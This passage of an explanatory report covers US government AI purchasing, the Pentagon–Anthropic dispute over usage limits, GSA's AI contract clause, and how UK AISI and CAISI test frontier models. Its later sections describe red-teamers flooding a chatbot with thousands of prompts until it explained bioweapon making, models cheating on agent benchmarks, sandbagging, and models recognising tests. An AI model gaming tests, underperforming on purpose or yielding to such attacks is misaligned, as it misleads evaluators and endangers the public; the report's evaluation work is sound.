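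USAi was free for its first year. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus usage costs since September 2026. In mid-October USAi's website said the rates were still being prepared, and GSA's price list of 25 November gives no amount. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that GSA wants to pass on its OneGov discounts to agencies that use the platform. But even a modest fee could discourage testing when an agency can order Gemini for 47 cents.

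### Is a new version worth its price?

GSA repeats its performance tests on leading models partly to judge whether new versions are worth their higher prices. Its officials also told GAO that they were running reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi.

An agency could compare versions in the same way on its own work. Suppose a new version raises accuracy on claims from 90 to 93 percent and costs 10 cents more per claim. On 100,000 claims, the agency pays $10,000 more and avoids 3,000 errors, or $3.33 per error avoided. If correcting an error takes a caseworker ten minutes and costs $8.33, the upgrade saves money. But detecting a three-point gain takes about 1,350 cases per version, so the office could easily miss it with its test of 680 claims. The old version may already be good enough for drafting emails, so the agency should probably keep the cheaper one for that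 task.

General chatbot use is harder to value. FedScoop reported that Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, called working out the return on investment "the big issue". He told MeriTalk (2026) that USAi's data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, which in his view favours paying for consumption over buying everyone a licence. Agencies can use such data to settle how to pay, but not to check whether the chatbot's answers were right.

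### What GSA has and hasn't published

The public can see USAi's list of models, its technical limits, many of the chatbot's instructions and GSA's advice to programmers. GSA does not appear to have published the models' scores, the number of questions in its tests or how it marks the answers. *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond to FedScoop's questions about current evaluation practices, the scoring and any plans to make assessments public.

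In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman promised a public report on USAi's first six months and said GSA owed the public "some transparency" about whether the platform was working. No public copy of that report appears to exist.

GSA has a good reason to keep its questions secret, since developers could train on them. That reason doesn't explain why it also withholds the scores and the method. Without them, an agency outside the platform can't use the results, and nobody outside government can check whether GSA's tests have the same faults as SWE-bench.

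To improve its evaluation methods, GSA signed an agreement in March 2026 with CAISI, which also evaluates models for national security risks. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the agreement will produce guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools agencies can use to measure performance afterwards. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI has also issued a draft guide to running automated benchmarks on language models.

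### Can central testing replace an agency's own?

Central testing is attractive because the tax service and the parks service would learn much the same from a hate-speech test, and few agencies could hire good red-teamers. Whitman counts access to GSA's evaluations among USAi's main benefits. NIST has also started a programme in which developers can voluntarily submit models for testing on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data directly addresses contamination, and it makes sense for one well-protected centre to hold it.

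But central testing is limited by the lack of a universal test for AI, a problem NIST officials raised with GAO. NIST says characteristics such as accuracy, privacy, reliability and security each need their own measurements, and calls context "crucial". Stevie Bergman of NIST told a conference that organisations adopting AI need to be equipped to work out which system is best for their own uses (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026).

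GSA does not present USAi as a full substitute either. Shive said agencies are obligated to vet what they buy. In its documentation, GSA makes teams that build their own applications fully responsible for safety and tells them to rerun representative tests whenever they change models or instructions.

The platform's privacy protections also limit what GSA can notice. Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, and what its staff enter into the models stays private to that agency. GSA sees how many people use the tools and for what purposes. If an update made a model worse at reading veterans' medical records, GSA's general tests might miss it, and VA caseworkers would probably notice first.

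However, GSA and the agencies can split the work. GSA could maintain the testing software, lend agencies a statistician and warn them when its own tests detect a change in a model. Each agency would supply the cases, the labels and the pass mark. A small agency without 680 closed cases of any one kind could pool its cases with those of agencies that do similar work, if privacy law allows it and their caseworkers can agree on the right answers.

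## Who decides how a purchased model may be used?

An office that has tested a model and likes the results still has to accept the developer's limits on its use. Developers write some of these limits into acceptable use policies and build others into the model as safeguards. A benefits office will rarely notice them. But the Pentagon objected to two of Anthropic's limits, and in February 2026 the disagreement led President Trump to order every federal agency to stop using the company's models.

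### From a contract to a ban

In July 2025, the Defense Department made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including sensitive military and intelligence work.

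Talks broke down in the last week of February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed making Anthropic provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree to the department's request "in good conscience". The next day Trump told all agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's products, but gave those that already relied on them six months to phase them out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

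Hegseth went further and announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to all its staff in December under the one-dollar deal, told them it was switching Claude off.

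Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal provisions. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. HHS staff and others regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* (2026). On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had blacklisted the company without giving it a chance to respond.

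In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the provision at issue did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

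Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies are free to buy it. Anthropic began returning to the civilian market well before either ruling. The government reactivated the company's status as a federal contractor on 12 June, and in July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restarted a Claude pilot it had cancelled in March, according to Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. GSA signed its new discount agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, and its price list of 25 November offers Claude to every federal agency. HHS, one of the first to switch Claude off, now intends to buy it without competing bids.

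### What each side wanted

The Pentagon argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. This argument is strong because Congress and the courts can restrain the department and voters can replace the president, whereas Anthropic's leaders are unelected. A vendor's rule can also be unclear when it matters most. If a human approves a list of targets and a drone chooses among them, an officer shouldn't need to ask the vendor whether that counts as "fully autonomous".

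The department also feared interference, because a developer decides what each new version of a model will refuse to do. The appeals court's majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude.

Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe. Developers have a good case for setting such limits, because some uses are lawful only because legislators haven't thought about them yet. Most surveillance laws date from a time when the government would have needed an enormous number of people to read millions of messages. A developer may also have seen its model fail in ways that a military customer has not, and can reasonably decline to sell it for weapons where one mistake could kill someone.

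The Pentagon can get out of this disagreement by buying from someone else. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But she held that the attempt to punish Anthropic across the whole government and the defence industry was unlawful. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth wanted to compel it to supply the military, and the government was later still discussing sensitive work involving the company's new Mythos model.

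### How hard Claude was to remove

Civilian agencies could drop Claude quickly. According to FedScoop, Commerce Department staff used it for reports and charts, the Idaho National Laboratory was testing it as a coding assistant, and Customs and Border Protection used it, among other models, to summarise documents. Staff can switch to another chatbot for this sort of work within a day. The FCC cancelled its pilot less than two weeks after the president's order.

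The military had a harder time removing Claude. Poulson, who writes an independent newsletter, reports that Claude was one of the models inside Palantir's Maven targeting software. By his account, the military used that software in more than 2,000 reported strikes on Iran over 96 hours, beginning in late February. If this is right, commanders were relying on Claude in combat in the same days the president ordered its removal. Replacing it would have meant testing a new model with Palantir's software and retraining the people who used it.

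The appeals court's decision allowed the Pentagon to "continue" removing Claude, so the work was apparently unfinished in late September, almost seven months after the order. The litigation may have slowed the removal, so the time taken doesn't reflect technical difficulty alone. Still, it suggests that a buyer that wants to be able to drop a supplier needs a tested replacement before a dispute begins.

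Anthropic's rivals were willing to sell to the Pentagon. *What Anthropic Refused*, an unsigned essay and therefore weak evidence, says that the Pentagon announced a list of eight companies on 1 May and that Anthropic was not on it. If so, the department had other suppliers to choose from within about nine weeks. This would not prove that all eight had accepted "all lawful purposes" in full. A developer can sign a contract with those words and still deliver a model that it has trained to refuse certain requests, which the department would discover only if someone tested the model.

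### GSA's first draft

On 6 March, a week after the ban, GSA published a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001. It would have applied to AI that contractors sold to the government and to AI they used while working for it. GSA dated the draft February, so it probably began writing it before the ban. Even so, Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) described the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor.

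GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The AI could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms set by the vendor or the company that made the model.

The ban on refusals came with an exception that made it hard to apply. GSA wrote that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. But developers create many refusals through training, so those refusals are in the weights. A vendor could have switched off a separate filter and delivered a model that still refused, and the two sides would have had to argue over whether it had broken the contract. GSA also required vendors to report within seven days any change that weakened the model's safety guardrails, but it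 gave no test for telling which safeguards to keep and which to drop.

An agency and a vendor could have changed the licence for a particular order by agreement. The agency could therefore have accepted a limit on use that it thought sensible, provided someone on its staff understood what the limit did.

### The second draft

Industry asked for more time, and GSA took the clause out of its next update to the schedule, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA published a heavily revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that GSA had dropped the sweeping licence, and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it had also dropped the ban on refusals.

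| Subject | Draft of 6 March 2026 | Draft of 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used in a contractor's work for it | LLMs that process government data |
| Government's right to use the AI | Any lawful government purpose | No lawful-purpose licence |
| Refusals under the vendor's policies | Banned, but no retraining required | Ban dropped |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for US systems |
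| Conflict with the vendor's terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| Protections for contractors | Few; the vendor keeps its base model | Protection for trade secrets and existing data, a limit on shutdown costs, and notice with time to fix a breach before termination |

### Objections and the final clause

Many companies objected that the March draft was too broad. Mondaq gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells VA a document tool built on another company's model. The firm would have been responsible for the model developer's compliance with every provision, even though it had accepted the developer's standard terms online and could not negotiate them. The ban on foreign components also drew criticism. A product made in Ohio could have violated the ban because it included one piece of AI software written in Canada.

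The June draft prompted different complaints. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that GSA wanted its requirements to apply throughout the supply chain, including to developers and operators with no direct government contract. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Vendors also disliked the rule that GSA's clause overrides their own terms, because federal policy is to buy commercial products on roughly the terms other customers get.

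Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned agencies about renewals, suggested at a GSA listening session in July defining what vendors must protect as information that exists only because the government used the AI. For example, if customs officers suddenly asked a chatbot a thousand questions about one port, a record of those questions could reveal an investigation even if none of them contained a secret.

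GSA told participants at that session that it wanted to protect public data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly, according to Alston & Bird (2026). It received more than 75 comments over the summer and conceded several points in the final clause, which it issued on 28 September. Subcontractors must follow the clause only if they handle government data, much as Nvidia had asked. GSA also added a definition close to Tillipman's, FedScoop reported. It capped a vendor's liability for shutdown costs at 25 percent of the order. The clause applies only when an LLM is a "material feature" of the purchase, which excludes a contractor's back-office tools, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

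GSA kept the rule that its clause overrides vendors' commercial agreements. Under the June draft, the government could suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and now it can suspend one at any time. Vendors must "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the United States, and must disclose whether anyone has modified the model to satisfy a foreign government, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported.

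The final clause should help when models change after purchase. GSA goes further than OMB here, because vendors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That would give the benefits office enough time to rerun its 680 test claims. If another company withdraws the underlying model, the vendor has five business days to report it.

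The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its regulations for a whole category of contracts without formal rulemaking. It appears to remain in force on that basis in December 2026. GSA has promised a formal rule with another round of public comment, but has given no date. GSA must include the clause in new solicitations and is to add it to existing schedule contracts through mass modifications. The clause doesn't cover contracts the Pentagon awards itself, so it would not have settled the argument with Anthropic.

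It also doesn't fully settle what happens to a developer's usage limits in civilian contracts. The government gets a licence to use the model, and GSA's terms take precedence over any that conflict with them. Whether a limit survives probably depends on how broadly the individual contract describes the licensed use, so agencies need to get that description right before they sign.

### Can a large buyer dictate terms without technical depth?

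In 2026, the government's size let it do a great deal without much technical knowledge. A single announcement ended thousands of civil servants' access to Claude. GSA got vendors to accept suspension at any time, government testing, and the precedence of its terms over theirs, conditions a small company could not have demanded.

But the Pentagon's size did not get it what it had asked for. There is no public sign that Anthropic dropped either restriction, and by November the company was selling to civilian agencies again. An agreement worth at most $200 million was small for a company that Poulson says is valued at $1.2 trillion. The more serious threat was to Anthropic's sales to the many companies that also work for the military. That threat relied on the government's power over other businesses rather than its own spending, and Lin ruled it unlawful. The appeals court let the Pentagon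 keep a narrower version that covers only contractors' work for the department.

Technical mistakes also weakened the government's position. Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have cleared up. Officials had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to Claude after installation. She found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court, which asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, sided with the Pentagon anyway. An engineer could have checked for the feared changes by running the same military tasks on each new version before installing it. Such tests would probably catch a new pattern of refusals, but they could miss a carefully hidden change.

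GSA's experience with its clause supports the same conclusion. In March it could insist on almost any terms, but it learned which ones were unworkable from the companies it was trying to bind. Consulting vendors is sensible and improved the final text, but a buyer with little expertise of its own can't easily tell a practical objection from a self-interested one. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage companies from speaking frankly to the government about how it should use their products. The government would then lose some of the advice it depends on.

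Enforcement also requires technical expertise. Vendors must tell GSA's customers within seven days if a change makes a model materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards. An agency that never tests the model has to trust the vendor to notice and report the change. A large buyer without technical staff can exclude a supplier or get one to sign its terms, but it can't tell whether the supplier is keeping its promises.

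### Do developers' limits protect the public?

If an agency doesn't understand a model well enough to know when it is dangerous, the developer's limits might prevent the worst uses. These limits have one clear advantage over government rules, because a model trained to refuse a request will usually refuse it even in an office with no AI specialist. Anthropic also showed that a developer can keep its limits under severe pressure.

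But these limits cover very little. Anthropic objected to two uses, and neither restriction kept Claude out of the targeting software Poulson describes, presumably because people still approved the strikes. Neither would stop an agency from wrongly refusing someone's disability benefits. A developer's policy typically prohibits certain purposes, but most of the harm a careless agency can do comes from using an unreliable model for an acceptable purpose.

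A developer may also be unable to see whether its customer is obeying its terms. GSA, with good reason, tells vendors to keep government data away from their own staff as far as possible. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into national security systems, which reassures the Pentagon but also means the company couldn't watch what the military did with Claude. That leaves the developer relying on the model's training and the contract. Someone may get round the training by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps, and the developer can hardly enforce the contract if it never learns of a breach.

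Developers can also change their minds, since they write their own usage policies. Competition gives them a reason to relax those policies, because a customer that dislikes one company's limits can go to another. Anthropic has allowed uses that some people would find surprising. According to Financial Times reporting cited by Poulson, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic employees on site to help. The public had no say in that choice, though it may be defensible.

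Developers' limits are therefore a useful backstop, mainly against a few extreme uses. They work best when the buyer also wants them and has staff who can check that they hold. Without those staff, an agency still gets some protection from a developer's refusal to build an autonomous weapon, but the limits do almost nothing to stop a chatbot from giving claimants the wrong deadline.

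## What can government AI institutes test with their own staff?

Testing a developer's safeguards requires trying to get past them, and few agencies employ anyone who can. The British government does this work through UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American government does it through CAISI, part of NIST. Both institutes test frontier models for dangers to the public, often before release.

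### How the institutes began

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them". That November he announced the British institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration set up its own AI Safety Institute the same year. The two institutes published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki.

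The British and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025. Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's director, called the British change a move to a "more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute, CAISI, towards national security risks and foreign AI, according to IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow.

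Government AI institutes measure what a model could do in anyone's hands, including a criminal's, and tell ministers, security agencies and the developer. A purchasing office, by contrast, tests whether a product suits its own work, and a regulator checks whether a company has obeyed the law. The institutes get unreleased models through voluntary agreements and have no power to set standards, fine a company or block a release. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with American car safety, where one federal agency runs the crash tests and also sets the standards.

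### Staff, money and computing power

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $15 million |
| Usual top pay below senior posts | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $195,000 |
| Computing power | Priority access to national supercomputing programmes | No comparable arrangement listed |
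| Leadership, November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also heads NIST |

The British figures for technical staff, funding and computing come from the AI Security Institute itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Associated Press reports a wider funding gap, with CAISI receiving about an eighth of the British budget. The estimates differ because Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 financial year, and not the $10 million that a federal technology fund lent it over two years. The loan supplies about a third of CAISI's $15 million budget for the year, so that part is temporary.

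In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, nearly twice its annual funding, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institutes differ in size because of the number of posts each can afford, not because of pay, since the ordinary pay ceilings are almost identical. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the top of the ordinary federal scale costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else. NIST can also pay senior researchers more under special rules. The London institute may still find it easier to recruit, because £145,000 is further above typical local salaries than $195,000 is in Washington.

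Some people give up a great deal of money to join a government AI institute. The New York Times reported that many of UK AISI's staff had walked away from pay packages worth millions of dollars. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion looked possible. Managers whom companies lend to the US Tech Force give up less, because they may keep their unvested shares.

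UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing facilities, though it does not own them. It can use them for its own experiments and to run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. The facilities are of little use for running Claude or ChatGPT, because the developers keep those models' weights private.

Both institutes have changed leaders recently, CAISI more abruptly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after a few months. UK AISI had an interim director, Beaumont, from September 2025. By the end of November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who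 signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The mandates of UK AISI and CAISI both cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. UK AISI also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, how people could control one that didn't, and how AI might manipulate its users. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks" and compares American models with foreign ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Those duties give CAISI a reason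 to judge American models more leniently than Chinese ones, even if its scientists don't act on it.

### How an institute runs an evaluation

To test whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help, an institute first needs access to the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards. Testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get it to do, while testing it without them shows what it could do if someone later got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

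Security specialists build a mock network and divide the attack into steps, so that a model that completes only some of them receives partial credit. For chemistry or biology, IFP expects CAISI to design tests with the departments that already have the experts, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

A model on its own only produces text. Engineers have to connect it to software, called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. A model with poor scaffolding can look much weaker than it is. IFP says testers therefore have to try several setups to find the one that brings out the model's full ability.

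The institutes also have to decide how long to let a model work on each task. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose one attempt at a task uses 100 million tokens at $4 per million. Ten attempts cost $4,000, or $40,000 if the model gets ten times as many tokens. Testing one model on twenty such tasks at the higher limit would cost $800,000. If CAISI divided its $15 million in the same proportions as IFP's cost estimates, it would have about $1 million a year for all its computing. It could afford one such evaluation a year unless the developer let it use the model for free.

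A score means little without a human baseline, which records how long skilled people take to do the same task or how often they succeed. A model that finishes a job that takes an expert ten minutes is much less worrying than one that finishes a job that takes an expert several days. Baselines are hard to produce because they take time from the same scarce experts who design the tests.

The testers then run the model repeatedly, because it may fail once and succeed the next time. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, testers who run it ten times will miss that ability about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

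After a test, someone has to read what the model did. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may book the flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking would miss.

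UK AISI has worked on several of these problems. Beaumont lists methods for analysing transcripts and a statistical technique for judging how reliable the evaluators are. The institute has also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. It also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that does may behave differently afterwards.

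Institute staff can test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. The New York Times watched four UK AISI specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

The final report often has several versions. The developer needs enough detail to repair the model, and security agencies need to know what attackers may soon be able to do. A public report has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. UK AISI keeps much of its research private for reasons like this, which makes its work harder for outsiders to check.

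### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI's best-known test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its first findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

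Three successes prove that a model can do this at least some of the time. They are much weaker evidence about how fast models are improving. If the two versions were equally capable, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version is probably better, but ten attempts each are too few to show by how much.

A small improvement at each step would produce this result. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would finish the attack 30 percent of the time with a 96.3 percent success rate per step, and 60 percent of the time with a 98.4 percent rate. A model can therefore go from rarely completing a long attack to usually completing it without improving dramatically at any step, so it is hard for officials to know how much warning they will get.

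UK AISI also estimates how fast models are improving from the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found recent models ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. For METR's software tasks, it calculated that the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months, a rate equal to about sevenfold growth in a year. Such trends are useful for planning, but they depend on which tasks the testers chose, and real companies have defenders who may notice an intruder. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), likewise described the institute's earlier results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

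The institute has also studied persuasion, which takes different skills. In 2025 it published a study in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants on what makes AI persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure than a questionnaire because people have to give something up. But people in a study have agreed to take part, while voters can refuse to engage.

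UK AISI has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, it got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests of over 30 models, found that safeguards were improving but that all of them remained vulnerable (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). Safeguards that take a specialist team six hours to get past would deter a casual user, but probably not a hostile government.

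### What CAISI has done

CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by June 2026. UK AISI's total is more than 30 models, a figure its parent department repeated in its annual report that July (DSIT, 2026). The totals aren't directly comparable because one model can go through several evaluations, but CAISI's is high for an organisation with less than a third of UK AISI's staff. Transformer says people in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in the city. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

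CAISI's most visible public work concerns Chinese models. It published an assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, with a title that mentioned "shortcomings and risks", and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Senator Ted Budd wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that this research had revealed significant security vulnerabilities and helped businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, but by then the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

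DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so CAISI can test the models on its own computers as often as it likes, without asking the companies. Other researchers can repeat the tests. Because CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, its unfavourable reports on Chinese competitors are more convincing when researchers with no such duty get the same results.

CAISI has also studied models that cheat in tests of AI agents. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by looking up the solution, as some did on SWE-bench Pro, or by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. A government that relies on scores alone could therefore overestimate a model that cheats, or underestimate one that sandbags. The work on cheating may be CAISI's most useful work for ordinary purchasing, because an agency that tests an AI agent on benefit claims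 faces the same problem.

### Who found the vulnerabilities?

Developers' system cards sometimes describe what outside testers found. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The cards are fairly strong evidence that UK AISI is good at this work. A company has little reason to announce that outsiders broke its safeguards unless they did, and its engineers can check the institute's claim by reproducing the attack.

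The cards are weaker evidence that CAISI is bad at finding vulnerabilities. UK AISI has a dedicated red team and far more people. Suppose the cards listed six vulnerabilities, and any tester at either institute was equally likely to have found each one. If three-quarters of the testers worked at UK AISI, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that CAISI found none of the six. CAISI may also have spent its time measuring what the models could do, or passed sensitive findings to the companies and security agencies on the condition that they not be published. The developers, who write the cards, may also have left out some of CAISI's findings.

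Even so, the contrast fits what is known about the two institutes' resources. UK AISI can keep specialists working on safeguards for years and build software that speeds up each new attack. Beaumont says UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks alone revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. CAISI has a few dozen people and many other duties, so it has to choose between those duties and this kind of work.

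### Institutes in other countries

Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia all have institutes. Many institutes cooperate through a network launched in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that UK AISI and its Australian counterpart had agreed to share findings, work on common testing methods and possibly exchange staff. Several institutes, including the American one, run evaluations with Inspect, UK AISI's free software. A small institute can therefore start testing without building everything itself, and concentrate on problems that UK AISI is likely to miss,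 such as whether safeguards work in Korean or Malay. But if everyone relies on the same software and test designs, they may all miss the same fault. Britain's influence over how others test will probably increase, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. UK AISI will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

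### How much skill does this prove?

UK AISI's record shows that a government can employ people who understand frontier models. Some of the best evidence comes from outside the institute. Developers have changed their safeguards because of its findings, a leading scientific journal has published its research, and other testers have adopted its software. DSIT's description of the institute as the leading government capability of its kind deserves less weight, since DSIT runs it. CAISI's hiring suggests that the United States can also recruit such people, though so far in much smaller numbers.

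Both institutes are best at finding faults, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. A red team needs to find only one way past a safeguard, but a regulator approving a model needs some assurance about all the ways nobody has tried. UK AISI does not claim to offer that assurance. Its directors told Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

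The institutes' skills also cover only part of what a smart buyer needs, so Britain could have the strongest government testing team in the world and still have a department that buys the wrong chatbot. Someone who can design a simulated network attack could help a benefits office test a chatbot, but would still need its caseworkers to say which errors matter, and is probably busy with the next frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and advise the institute not to take charge of introducing AI into public services.

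## How far do government evaluators depend on the companies they test?

Developers keep the weights of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, so UK AISI and CAISI needed the developers' permission to test them. The developers also control much of what the testers can see and how long they have.

### The access agreements

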